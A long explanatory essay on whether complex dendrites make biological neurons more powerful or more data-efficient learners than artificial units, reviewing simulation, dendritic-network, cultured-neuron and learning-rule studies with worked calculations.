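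The team built detailed simulations of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, using three-dimensional reconstructions of real cells. They included three cells per species from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. Each simulated cell received random excitatory and inhibitory signals across its dendrites, at rates that made it fire about once a second. The team ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each cell, or about 33 hours of activity. They trained a three-layer network, with 128 units per layer, on 10,000 of these runs and tested it on 1,000 unseen ones. They repeated the training three times from different random starting points.

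They then converted the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index, or FCI:

*FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(100)*

The index is 0 if the AUC is 0.999, and 1 if it is 0.9. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the team's public release of the trained networks, lists the results for every cell. For one rat cell from layer 2, the AUC was 0.99763, so the error, 1 − AUC, was 0.00237. Multiplying the error by 1,000 gives 2.37, which has a base-10 logarithm of 0.375. Dividing that by 2, the logarithm of 100, gives an FCI of 0.19. For a human cell from layers 2/3, the AUC was 0.99277, and the same calculation gives an FCI of 0.43.

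The human cell's error is three times as large (7.23 / 2.37 = 3.05), but the network ranks more than 99 percent of the pairs correctly for both cells. For all 24 cells, its AUC exceeds 0.991, the earlier work's standard for a good imitation. That standard is more lenient than it sounds because spikes are rare. A cell that fires once a second is silent for about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. At the human cell's error of 0.00723, the network ranks an average of seven of those silent milliseconds as more likely to contain a spike than the millisecond that does, compared with two or three for the rat cell. The network also missed some spikes.

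This pair also exaggerates the typical difference. The average FCI was 0.38 for human cells and 0.22 for rat cells, which corresponds to about twice the error for human cells. The lowest human score, 0.31, was still above the highest rat score, 0.25. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so scores of 0.43 and 0.19 don't mean that one cell is 2.3 times as complex as the other. If an AUC of 0.9999 counted as zero instead of 0.999, the same two cells would score 0.62 and 0.46, a ratio of 1.35.

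Human cells are harder to predict than rat cells because of their size and their synapses. The total surface area of the dendrites alone accounted for 74 percent of the variation in scores. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the difference between the species shrank, though human cells still scored higher on average. Human synapses raised the scores of both rat-shaped and human-shaped cells. In the simulations, human NMDA receptors were more powerful and more sensitive to voltage than rat receptors, and neither property had much effect without the other. On one branch of a human cell, about 35 active human synapses triggered the steep rise of an NMDA spike, while 50 rat synapses did not.

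Part of human neurons' lead in complexity may come from having more inputs rather than from combining them in a more intricate way. The simulations put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so a larger cell has more inputs for the network to process. Tore and colleagues report an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human cells in layers 2/3, about twice the 5.5 millimetres in rodents. The number of inputs can't explain the synapse results, because swapping the synapses doesn't change how many there are.

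The simulated dendrites are also simpler than real ones. They contain NMDA receptors but none of the other voltage-sensitive channels in real dendrites, because few models of those channels have been checked against human data. For example, they lack the calcium spikes that let human dendrites compute exclusive-or, so the study could underestimate how complex human cells are. The random input signals may distort the scores in either direction, since the input to a working brain is full of patterns. The scores also depend on the network that imitates the cells, although Aizenbud and colleagues found almost the same ranking of cells with two layers and with seven.

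The university's announcement of the study went further than the evidence. Steigman writes that human neurons outdo those of "other mammals", but the researchers compared them only with rat neurons and left other primates for future work. Steigman also gives telling cats from dogs as an example of what such a cell can compute, but no cell in the study had to classify anything. The synapses stayed fixed throughout, and only the artificial network learned. A high FCI means that a neuron is hard for that network to learn about, not that the neuron itself is good at learning.

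### How much of the complexity is useful?

Byrnes doubts that most of this complexity matters for intelligence. In a forum discussion of the 2021 result (St Jules, 2021, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*), Byrnes argued that the useful function of any physical part is simpler than its full behaviour. A transistor in a computer chip only has to be on or off, but even a rough description of its physics takes three equations with 22 parameters. Someone who measured a chip by how hard its transistors are to simulate would greatly overestimate what it computes. Byrnes expects the useful part of what a dendrite does to resemble a few simple AND and OR operations.

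Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, made a similar point by comparing the neuron to a falling leaf. Geoffrey Irving pointed out that the experiment didn't test the reverse, how many biological neurons it takes to imitate one artificial unit exactly. That might also take many, and the figure of 1,000 would then partly reflect how different the two are. Irving thought this difference could easily account for a factor of ten. The number of units needed per neuron might fall further for whole networks, since imitating a million neurons together might not take a million times as many units as imitating one.

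St Jules answered that a neuron, unlike a leaf, can be put to different uses. Changing the strengths of its synapses changes the function it computes, so some of its complexity may be settings the brain can use. The experiment is at least weak evidence for this, because a neuron that one artificial unit could imitate would have no hidden abilities. After the discussion, St Jules guessed that a biological neuron is worth about 10 artificial ones rather than 1,000.

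A defender of complex neurons can also question the comparison with transistors. Engineers design digital chips so that the messy details of each transistor don't affect the result, but evolution had no such constraint and could make use of any quirk that helped an animal survive. Byrnes accepts this for microscopic worms, which have so few neurons that they need to use everything each one can do. He thinks human intelligence is different because its algorithms must consist of specific, clear-cut operations. But that is an assumption about how the cortex works, and people who think dendrites matter don't have to accept it.

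Even on Byrnes's account, a neuron with dendrites can do more than a point neuron, which can't compute the OR of two ANDs needed to recognise a blue disk or an orange square. The dispute is over whether a neuron is as useful as a handful of simple units or as hundreds. Imitating neurons more accurately won't settle this, because an imitation copies useless behaviour as well as useful behaviour. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more informative experiment, which is to adjust the synapses of a simulated neuron until it performs a meaningful task, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the simulated neuron did much better than a two-layer model with the same branches and synapses, at least some of the complexity the model leaves out would be useful.

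## Do networks of dendrite-like units learn more from the same data?

Networks of dendrite-like units can match ordinary networks with far fewer weights, at least on simple image tasks. This doesn't show that they can learn from fewer examples, because the main experiments trained every network on the same amount of data.

A network can need fewer parameters than another without needing less data. Suppose two networks train on 54,000 pictures of clothes, and both then recognise 90 percent of new ones. One has 500,000 weights and the other 10,000, so the second is 50 times as parameter-efficient. If both would reach only 80 percent when trained on 5,000 pictures, they are equally data-efficient. Having fewer parameters can even increase the data needed, since larger language models usually need fewer tokens than smaller ones to reach the same error.

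Dendrite-like units might still help a network learn from less data if they prevent overfitting. A network with many weights can overfit by memorising accidental details of its training examples, which makes it do worse on new ones. This usually gets worse as the number of training examples falls.

### The same accuracy with fewer weights

*Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2024) tested such a structure on image recognition. In these networks, each branch is a point neuron that receives only 16 pixels. It sends its output to a single cell body, which adds up the outputs of its branches and applies a second nonlinear function. The cell bodies then feed an output layer with one unit per category. Backpropagation trains all the weights, as in an ordinary network.

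Most of the saving comes from connections that the dendritic network never had. A picture in the Fashion MNIST dataset, which shows items of clothing, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Take an ordinary network with layers of 512 and 256 units and ten outputs, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer before it. Leaving out a few minor parameters, it has:

*784 × 512 + 512 × 256 + 256 × 10 = 535,040 weights*

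A dendritic network with 512 branches and 256 cell bodies has the same number of units, but far fewer weights:

*16 × 512 + 512 + 256 × 10 = 11,264 weights*

Chavlis and Poirazi tried several ways of choosing a branch's pixels. In the local version, they come from a 4 × 4 patch at a random place in the image. In another version, they come from anywhere in the image, and in a third, all the branches of one cell body get their pixels from neighbouring patches. With any of these, the dendritic networks matched the ordinary network's best accuracy with 10 to 1,000 times fewer weights. The local version used its weights most efficiently, and the table compares its most accurate networks with the most accurate ordinary ones.

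| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, dendritic | Loss, ordinary | Loss, dendritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0% | 98.5% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 89.3% | 90.3% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Kuzushiji MNIST (Japanese characters) | 91.6% | 91.9% | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Extended MNIST (letters and digits) | 83.4% | 83.2% | 2.09 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 49.1% | 57.0% | 2.05 | 1.27 |

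The two networks have similar accuracy except on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where both do badly. Standard image networks passed 90 percent on that dataset more than a decade ago.

The dendritic networks had a much lower loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes most heavily. On letters and digits, the two kinds of network made about the same number of mistakes, but the ordinary one had more than three times the loss, so it must have been far more confident when it was wrong. On the clothing pictures, larger ordinary networks overfitted more, while dendritic ones did not overfit at any size Chavlis and Poirazi tried. Standard remedies, such as stopping the training early, helped the ordinary networks, but the dendritic ones still did better.

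This resistance to overfitting is the best reason in the study to expect better data efficiency. But every network trained on 90 percent of the training images, which means 54,000 pictures of clothes or 45,000 photographs, and none of the experiments in the main text reduced that number. Chavlis and Poirazi also calculated an "efficiency score" that takes into account how long a network trained. The score counts passes through the training set, though, and each pass shows the network the same pictures again. A network can therefore earn a better score by training for less time, without needing fewer pictures. (Their tests with noisy images, and with one category at a time, concern robustness and continual learning.)

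The dendritic networks in the study have both restricted inputs and tree-like connections. When Chavlis and Poirazi gave every branch input from the whole image, the networks no longer saved weights but still resisted overfitting. Restricting the inputs of ordinary networks made those more efficient too. Randomly connected networks with equally few connections came even closer to the dendritic networks when they sampled the image in the same way. The dendritic networks kept an advantage over all of these, but it was smaller than their advantage over a fully connected network.

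### The same number of weights

A second study with Poirazi among its authors reached a different conclusion. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, asked what the nonlinear branches contribute once both networks have the same number of weights. Their unit has *K* branches. Branch *j* is a point neuron with the nonlinear function σ, and the cell body simply adds up the branches' outputs:

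*dⱼ = σ(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ)*

*h = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K*

The difference from *K* separate point neurons is that the next layer receives only the sum *h*, and never learns which branch was active.

A neuron with four branches has four times as many weights as a point neuron with the same inputs, so a fair comparison uses fewer branched neurons. A layer of 8 point neurons with 8 inputs each has 8 × 8 = 64 weights. A layer of 4 neurons, each with 4 branches that receive 4 inputs, also has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 weights. In general, a layer of neurons with *K* branches each must be narrower by a factor of √*K*.

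Wu and colleagues applied this rule to ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and trained the resulting networks on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 1, 4, 16 or 64 branches per neuron, which left all, half, a quarter or an eighth of the original neurons. Accuracy stayed about the same with as few as a quarter of the neurons. The pattern was the same in larger networks, in networks with 85 percent of their weights removed, and in further tests that included speech recognition. Wu and colleagues concluded that nonlinear branches have little effect on how much a network can learn with a given number of weights.

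They did not vary the number of training images either. But with the same number of weights and the same data, a much more data-efficient network should often be more accurate, and the network of dendrite-like units was not. ImageNet is a poor test of this, because a network as small as ResNet-18 may be limited by its capacity rather than by the number of examples. The team reported similar conclusions on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per category. This is evidence against a large reduction in the data needed for image recognition, but not against one that appears only when examples are very scarce.

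Wu and colleagues attribute most of the extra capacity in earlier work to sparse connections, meaning that each unit has few inputs, and to small branches, which avoid redundancy. They call the two studies complementary, because Chavlis and Poirazi did not specifically separate out the effect of sparse weights. This is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the large benefit in the earlier study, since Chavlis and Poirazi did compare their networks with randomly connected sparse ones and still found an advantage, though a smaller one.

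The choice of comparison network probably explains much of the rest. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image and the same weights apply to every patch. It already has the local sampling that Chavlis and Poirazi's branches added to an ordinary network. A dendritic version can therefore gain only from the branches themselves, which added little.

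### Dendrites as a way to save wire

If dendrites don't make a network learn more, their complexity needs another explanation. Wu and colleagues propose that dendrites reduce the energy needed for communication between neurons. A neuron with many branches condenses a lot of local computation into one output, so fewer signals have to travel far. Levy and Calvert (2021), whom Wu and colleagues cite, estimate that communication in the cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation.

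The saving in wire follows from some simple geometry. Suppose a layer of *D* point neurons receives input from another layer of *D*, which makes *D²* connections. With *K* branches per neuron, only *D*/√*K* neurons send signals, but each has to reach *D*√*K* synapses, so the total is the same. On a flat sheet, the shortest tree of wires linking *n* random points has a length roughly proportional to √*n*. The total length of wire is therefore proportional to:

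*(D / √K) × √(D√K) = D^1.5 / K^0.25*

With 16 branches, the layer needs half as much wire as a layer of point neurons. In three dimensions, the same reasoning gives a reduction of about 37 percent. The total wiring is shorter because a fibre that has already reached a neighbourhood can serve many synapses there with little extra wire. The team's simulations of 1,024-neuron layers confirmed a clear advantage, but they left out the resources needed to gather signals inside the dendrites, for which there is little biological data.

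A network that passes on fewer numbers may also use less energy on a computer, because fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Dendritic units might also save memory during training. In the example with 64 weights, the program has to store 128 bits for the point neurons but could store only 80 for the dendritic ones, because it needs only one bit per branch to record whether the branch was active.

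*Dendrites and Efficiency* (Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi, 2023), a review of such savings, describes a model of the hippocampus in which storing a memory took far fewer neurons when certain cells had nonlinear dendrites. These savings would favor the evolution of complex neurons even if such neurons did nothing for data efficiency, so the existence of elaborate dendrites is weak evidence that people learn quickly because of them.

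The review does mention faster learning when it discusses the brain's ability to replace synapses. Mice without the CCR5 gene replace synapses unusually quickly and learn to associate a place or signal with danger much faster than other mice. A simulated network of spiking neurons also learned to tell two handwritten digits apart faster, and with fewer weights, when it could replace synapses. Makarov and colleagues think the mice learn faster because they form stable clusters of synapses more easily. These clusters work partly by triggering local spikes, so dendrites may contribute to the faster learning, but neither experiment compared nonlinear branches with linear ones.

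### More neurons or more complex ones?

Wu and colleagues gave their units several branches but no memory. The ELM neuron, which imitated a simulated rat cell with a few thousand parameters, also has memory units that fade at different rates. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, connected many ELM neurons into networks and asked how best to spend a fixed number of parameters. The budget *P* is the number of neurons *N* times the parameters in each, which consist of *e* for the neuron's internal workings and *c* for its connections:

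*P = N × (e + c)*

One of the tasks was to predict the next character in Enwik8, a text of 100 million bytes from Wikipedia. Adding neurons improved the predictions, and so did making each neuron more complex. But for a fixed number of parameters, the best networks had a moderate number of moderately complex neurons. At one size, the best network had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. With four times as many parameters, the best had 1,024 neurons with 25 memory units each. A moderate number of moderately complex neurons also worked best on a second task, adding two spoken digits.

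Spieler and colleagues explain this by treating each neuron as a noisy messenger. They estimate the useful information *I* in a layer as:

*I = ½ × [log₂(1 + s/1^β) + log₂(1 + s/2^β) + … + log₂(1 + s/N^β)]*

Here *s* is the strength of a neuron's signal relative to its noise, and it rises with the neuron's complexity up to a limit. Each neuron adds one term to the sum. The terms shrink because later neurons increasingly repeat what earlier ones contribute, and β sets how fast they shrink. Making the neurons more complex enlarges every term, but fewer neurons then fit within the budget. In a large layer, an additional neuron contributes little, so it is better to use some of a growing budget to make the neurons more complex. After Spieler and colleagues fitted four constants and a conversion to prediction error, the formula reproduced the main patterns in their results.

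This result favours complex neurons more than Wu and colleagues' does, because here the simplest units performed worse with the same number of parameters. The studies don't necessarily conflict. Text and speech unfold over time, so units with memory have an advantage they wouldn't have with still photographs, and weakening the neurons' memory and integration shifted the optimum towards more and simpler units. The benefit may therefore come as much from memory as from anything like a dendrite. Many ordinary networks also have memory, and the study mostly compared ELM networks with one another.

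Spieler and colleagues kept the training set-up fixed and suggested varying the amount of data in future work.

### The value of choosing the right inputs

A follow-up with two of the same authors separates the effect of a neuron's complexity from the effect of which inputs it receives. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) gave ELM neurons either random inputs or a receptive field, meaning inputs from one region of what the senses can register. A receptive field covered neighbouring sound frequencies for spoken digits and one direction of motion for hand gestures. Both setups had the same number of parameters.

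Receptive fields improved accuracy on new examples, but only when they suited the task. Tuning neurons to directions of motion improved recognition of gestures but not of objects, where the motion came from the recording method and carried no information. Scrambling the order of the frequencies or directions removed the benefit. Networks in which every neuron received all the frequencies had more connections but overfitted more and did worse.

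The benefit of receptive fields also shrank as the neurons became more complex. When neurons had the most memory units, those with random inputs recognised spoken digits as well as those with receptive fields. Complex neurons can apparently learn which inputs belong together, so they benefit less than simple ones from having the groupings built in.

The receptive field acts as a prior, an assumption about the task built into the network before training. Such priors reduce the amount of data needed. Adorante and colleagues cite Lahoti and others (2024), who compared fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks and found that those with stronger built-in structure needed less data to reach a given performance. Chavlis and Poirazi's local branches resemble the locally connected networks, so they probably save some data on images too. But simple units with the same wiring would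 also save data, so this supports the view that wiring matters for data efficiency more than it supports the neuron-complexity argument.

### Living neurons against algorithms

Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, has compared real neurons with AI directly. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the original experiment, which connected cultures of mouse or human brain cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Each culture grew from about a million cells on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells, and activity in other regions moved the paddle. The cells received a short, regular burst of stimulation after a hit and four seconds of random stimulation after a miss.

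Both kinds of culture kept the ball in play longer in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first five, and in those last 15 minutes they outperformed several controls, including a set-up with no cells. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) describes a widespread negative reaction from other scientists. It addresses the claims about intelligence and sentience, and came before the comparison with AI.

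Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*. They gave three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) only 70 rallies each, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes. They trained 150 copies of each algorithm from different starting points and compared them with 174 sessions of human cells and 110 of mouse cells. In the last 15 minutes, or the equivalent for the algorithms, the cultures had longer rallies than all three algorithms. Only the cultures had significantly lengthened their rallies since the first five minutes. Given tens of thousands of rallies, the algorithms overtook the cultures.

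This does measure data efficiency, unlike the studies of dendritic networks. But in the main comparison, the algorithms received an image of 40 × 40 pixels, while the cells received input through only eight electrodes. Khajehnejad and colleagues regard the cells' success with so little input as a further sign of efficiency. The smaller input could equally have made the task easier for the cells, because an algorithm that receives 1,600 pixels first has to learn which of them show the ball.

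The team anticipated this objection and tested two simpler inputs. The algorithms did no better with them, but neither input was a fair match for what the cells received. According to an earlier version of the study, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024), the cells received the ball's position relative to the paddle. The input designed to resemble this most closely gave the algorithms the ball's position on the screen but nothing about the paddle, so they could not tell whether to move it up or down. The other input covered both ball and paddle but, as described, gave only the change between the last two readings, which shows how they are moving but not where they are.

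Other details also weaken the result. The human cells started out worse than some of the algorithms, which makes their improvement look larger. With one of the simpler inputs, A2C still had a greater share of long rallies than the human cells at the end. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms that learn a model of the game may need fewer attempts than the three they chose. They also found that a program inspired by theories of the brain, running on ordinary computer hardware, learned faster than the standard algorithms.

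Even if the living cultures beat the algorithms in a fair comparison, we would learn little about dendrites, because the cultures and algorithms also differ in their number of units, the way they learn, and almost everything else. To isolate the effect of dendrites, researchers would have to disable their local spikes while leaving the rest of the cell alone. Blocking NMDA receptors would not achieve this, because neurons also use them to strengthen synapses, so the drug would interfere with learning.

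### An experiment that would settle more

Artificial networks make it much easier to change one thing at a time. Researchers could train a network of point neurons and a dendritic network with the same number of weights on 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of a dataset, then plot each network's error against the number of examples on a logarithmic scale. The horizontal distance between the two curves would show how many times more examples one network needs to reach the same error as the other.

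Accuracy at a single amount of data can't replace these curves. Over a certain range, a network's error often falls roughly as *n^(−b)*, where *n* is the number of examples and *b* sets how fast more data helps. If both networks have the same *b*, the saving in data is:

*saving = (error of point network / error of dendritic network)^(1/b)*

On CIFAR-10, Chavlis and Poirazi's ordinary network had an error of 50.9 percent, and the local dendritic one had 43.0 percent. That difference would be worth 1.75 times as much data if *b* were 0.3, or more than five times as much if *b* were 0.1. Telling which value is closer would require varying the number of examples. Both multiples are far smaller than the 100,000-fold gap in data between a leading language model and a child. If the same formula held over such a range, closing that gap would require an error about 32 times lower at *b* = 0.3, or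 about three times lower at *b* = 0.1.

Both networks would also need the same pattern of inputs, or the experiment would again measure the value of local wiring. Each should get the same amount of computation and equally careful tuning. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would help, since a large network of point neurons might need less data than a small one, and a company with a big data centre could use the large one.

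Language would be the most relevant test, and most of what the experiment needs already exists. Wu and colleagues have put dendritic units into a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and the BabyLM challenge provides the training text and the tests. If a dendritic transformer trained on 10 million words scored as well as an otherwise identical one trained on 100 million, the units alone would have cut the data needed tenfold.

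## Do dendrites give the brain a better learning rule?

According to most theories of dendritic learning, dendrites help the brain approximate backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all current AI. If they do, that would explain how people master difficult skills, but not how they do it with so little data. To explain human data efficiency, a learning rule would have to get more out of each example than backpropagation does. Experiments on mice have shown synapses changing in ways that look quite unlike backpropagation, but so far only small simulations suggest that a brain-like rule could need less data.

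### The credit assignment problem

Consider a chain of three neurons, A, B and C. A's activity *a* drives B, and B's activity *b* drives C. Without the nonlinear functions, the activities are:

*b = w₁a*

*c = w₂b*

Suppose *a* = 1, *w₁* = 0.5 and *w₂* = 2, so *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 1. If C should have produced 1.5, the error is 0.5. Raising either weight would reduce the error. Credit assignment means working out how much to change each one.

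Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards. The effect of *w₂* on the output depends on B's activity. The effect of *w₁* depends on A's activity and also on *w₂*, because any change in B reaches C through *w₂*. With a learning rate of 0.1, the changes are:

*change in w₂ = 0.1 × error × b = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025*

*change in w₁ = 0.1 × (error × w₂) × a = 0.1 × (0.5 × 2) × 1 = 0.1*

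The new weights are 2.025 and 0.6, which raise C's output to 1.215 and cut the error from 0.5 to 0.285. In a larger network, a unit may feed several others. Each of them contributes its error times the connecting weight, and the first unit's error is the sum of these contributions times the slope of its nonlinear function.

The brain probably can't do this literally, because of the term *error × w₂*. The synapse from A to B sits on neuron B, but the right change to it depends on the strength of a different synapse, the one on C. Signals cross a synapse in only one direction, so the error can't travel back through the same synapses. A separate return path would need the same weights as the forward path, and biologists know of no mechanism that copies the strength of one synapse to another. This is called the weight transport problem. If *w₂* were negative, the same error would require lowering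 *w₁* instead of raising it, so a return path with the wrong weights can make performance worse.

*Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) describes a second problem, timing. The error is available only after activity has passed through the whole network, and by then the neurons may be responding to something else. For tasks that unfold over time, the standard version of backpropagation also replays the network's past activity in reverse.

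Simpler rules avoid these problems but learn less. Hebb's rule strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together, and it uses no error signal. Chemicals such as dopamine can add a signal of success or failure, but they spread slowly and reach many neurons at once. Another approach sends errors back through fixed random weights. The forward weights tend to align with these, but the method does poorly in deep networks and on harder tasks.

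### A dendrite that predicts its own cell

*Learning by the Dendritic Prediction of Somatic Spiking* (Urbanczik and Senn, 2014) showed how a dendrite could supply an error signal within a single neuron. The model neuron has a dendrite with voltage *V* and a cell body with voltage *U*. The inputs to the dendrite have adjustable weights. Other inputs go straight to the cell body and provide a teaching signal by pulling its voltage towards a target.

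Without the teacher, the cell body's voltage would settle slightly below the dendrite's, because some current leaks away:

*V\* = V × 2 / (2 + 0.1)*

Here 2 is the strength of the coupling between dendrite and cell body, and 0.1 is the leak. *V\** is the dendrite's "prediction", in the sense that it is the voltage the cell body would have if the dendrite alone were driving it. A function φ converts voltage into a firing rate, in spikes per millisecond:

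*φ(x) = 0.15 / (1 + 0.5 × e^(5(1 − x)))*

On this scale, 0 is the resting voltage and 1 is roughly the threshold for firing. Averaged over many spikes, the weight of a synapse changes by:

*Δw = η × [φ(U) − φ(V\*)] × h(V\*) × PSP*

The term in brackets is the error, which is the difference between the actual and the predicted firing rate. PSP is the current effect of the synapse's recent input on the dendrite, *h* is the slope of the logarithm of φ, and η is the learning rate.

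Suppose the dendrite's voltage is 0.84, so *V\** is 0.8 and the predicted rate is 0.064 spikes per millisecond. The teacher pulls the cell body up to 1, where the neuron fires at 0.100. An input spike that reached the synapse five milliseconds ago gives a PSP of about 0.06, and *h* is 2.88. With an illustrative learning rate of 1, the weight grows each millisecond by:

*(0.100 − 0.064) × 2.88 × 0.06 ≈ 0.006*

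If the teacher instead pulled the cell body down to 0.6, the rate would fall to 0.032 and the weight would shrink by slightly less than that. A synapse without recent input has a PSP of 0, so its weight stays the same.

In the full rule, actual spikes replace φ(*U*). Each spike raises the weight, and each millisecond without a spike lowers it a little. The spikes can affect the synapse because they also travel back from the cell body into the dendrites. As the weights change, the dendrite's prediction approaches the cell body's voltage, which itself moves closer to the target. Eventually the dendrite produces the target by itself, the teacher has no further effect, and the weight changes cancel out on average. A simulated network of 500 such neurons learned four patterns of activity and could later reproduce them after a brief prompt.

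*Learning of Precise Spike Times with Homeostatic Membrane Potential Dependent Synaptic Plasticity* raises two objections to the rule. First, the rule needs an estimate of the firing rate that the dendrite's voltage implies, but the model includes no explicit mechanism for making one. Second, it requires a one-way barrier that stops the cell body's voltage from affecting the dendrite. Urbanczik and Senn had partly answered the second objection with simulations in which some current flows back. They also acknowledged that the evidence for this kind of voltage-dependent learning was circumstantial.

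### Passing errors back along the chain

In the three-neuron chain, this rule could train C, which has a target, but not B, because nothing specifies what B should do. Later models solve this by giving each neuron a separate compartment for errors, usually the apical dendrite, the long branch that reaches towards the surface of the cortex. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, an early example, started from the observation that sensory signals mostly reach the lower branches of a pyramidal cell, while feedback from higher areas mostly reaches its apical dendrite.

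In one group of these models, local inhibitory neurons learn to cancel the feedback that B normally receives from C. Suppose C's usual activity is 1, and a teacher nudges it to 1.1. B's apical dendrite then receives 1.1 × 2 = 2.2 through a return connection of strength 2. The inhibitory neurons still subtract the usual 1 × 2 = 2, which leaves 0.2. This remainder is the nudge multiplied by *w₂*, as backpropagation requires. It shifts the voltage of B's cell body, and a rule much like Urbanczik and Senn's then adjusts the synapse from A.

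The example works only because the return connection has the same strength as *w₂*. Dendrites give a neuron a place to receive the error, but they don't solve the weight transport problem by themselves. Some models use random fluctuations in activity to learn suitable return weights. The cancellation must also be almost perfect, and von Hünerbein and colleagues say it is unclear whether this design can pass useful errors across more than two brain areas. A related design, which uses a separate population of neurons for errors, has worked across several areas. To deal with the delays, some models make neurons respond to where their voltage is heading as well as to its current value.

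Burst-based rules let one neuron send both kinds of signal through the same output fibre. Input to the lower branches determines how often the neuron produces an "event", either a single spike or a rapid burst of several. Input to the apical dendrite changes the probability that an event is a burst. The weight change is proportional to:

*(bursts − usual share of bursts × events) × recent input*

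If a neuron normally bursts in 20 percent of events, 20 events should include 4 bursts. Six bursts would strengthen the synapses that were recently active, and two bursts would weaken them. Some synapses respond mainly to bursts, and others respond to a burst much as they do to a single spike, so the receiving neurons can separate the two signals. Detailed simulations with spikes have handled only small problems such as exclusive-or, but versions that replace spikes with smooth averages can classify images.

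Von Hünerbein and colleagues conclude from such models that dendritic compartments are necessary for learning that is powerful, uses only local information and runs continuously. A point neuron has only one value, so it can't represent both its current activity and its target activity at the same time. Chemical signals are too slow and too widespread to carry a precise error signal, so the neuron's own compartments are the natural place for one.

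This is a good argument that dendrites are useful for learning in the brain, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. The review discusses alternatives, such as storing an error in the concentration of calcium, separating activity and error in time, or using fast signals for one and slow signals for the other. Nobody has shown that these can train deep networks as the dendritic models do, or ruled them out. Whittington and Bogacz's earlier circuit, which mirrors backpropagation, uses separate error neurons and no compartments. The dendritic models also need only two or three compartments, fewer than the dozens of branches on a pyramidal cell. Von Hünerbein and colleagues speculate that the other branches might keep errors from different senses or contexts apart.

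### Would an approximation of backpropagation save data?

Suppose one program trains a network by backpropagation, and another simulates dendrites that make exactly the same change to every weight. After any number of examples, the two networks are identical, so the dendrites don't let the network learn from fewer examples. If the brain's rules only approximate backpropagation, they will usually do somewhat worse.

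Dendrites could be essential to human learning and still offer nothing to a computer, which can store every unit's activity and copy any weight. *Reinforcement learning in dendritic structures* (Schiess, Urbanczik and Senn, 2011) points out that when a neuron fires, the spike travels back into its branches and gives each of them immediate feedback. A network of point neurons would need extra return connections to do the same. In the same team's simulations for *Gradient estimation in dendritic reinforcement learning* (2012), this feedback greatly improved learning compared with signals confined to a single branch. But a program running backpropagation already gives every simple unit its own error without this feedback.

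Local rules might still save energy by moving less data, but this wouldn't reduce the number of examples needed, and neither would the saving in wire that Wu and colleagues propose. Another dendritic model can learn long sequences with as few as 30 internal neurons, while rival models need thousands. The saving is in neurons, and the rival models also use brain-like learning rules, so this isn't evidence of an advantage over backpropagation.

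Some dendritic rules depart from backpropagation in ways that could plausibly save data. One adjusts each error for how unpredictable the situation is:

*adjusted error = (observation − prediction) / variance*

If a neuron's prediction is 10 and the observation is 12, the error of 2 is divided by the variance, so it stays at 2 when the variance is 1 but falls to 0.5 when the variance is 4. The network therefore learns faster from reliable evidence than from noisy evidence. Another rule broadcasts the output error to every layer and approximates Gauss–Newton optimisation, a method that can update weights in a better direction than ordinary backpropagation. Both are reasons to think that the brain could have a more efficient learning rule, but an AI system wouldn't need complex neurons to use either method. Dividing by a variance is easy in ordinary software, and Gauss–Newton is an established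 numerical method.

The best-known claim of greater data efficiency is for prospective configuration, which Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues proposed in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024. The neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to preserve it. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result.

The paper's example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day an ear injury prevents it from hearing the water. Backpropagation would weaken connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect the smell less strongly. Prospective configuration adjusts the connections leading to the smell at the same time to compensate, so the bear still expects to smell salmon. In simulations, prospective configuration reduced interference between the things a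 network learned, and it did better than backpropagation when data were scarce or examples arrived one at a time.

That is the right kind of evidence for a better learning rule, but the simulations used small networks and simple tasks. Letting the network settle also takes extra computation for every example. More importantly for the neuron-complexity argument, prospective configuration doesn't depend on dendrites, since it occurs in models with simple units and separate neurons for errors. If it turned out to explain human data efficiency, AI developers could use the rule without simulating complex neurons.

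### Learning after a single event

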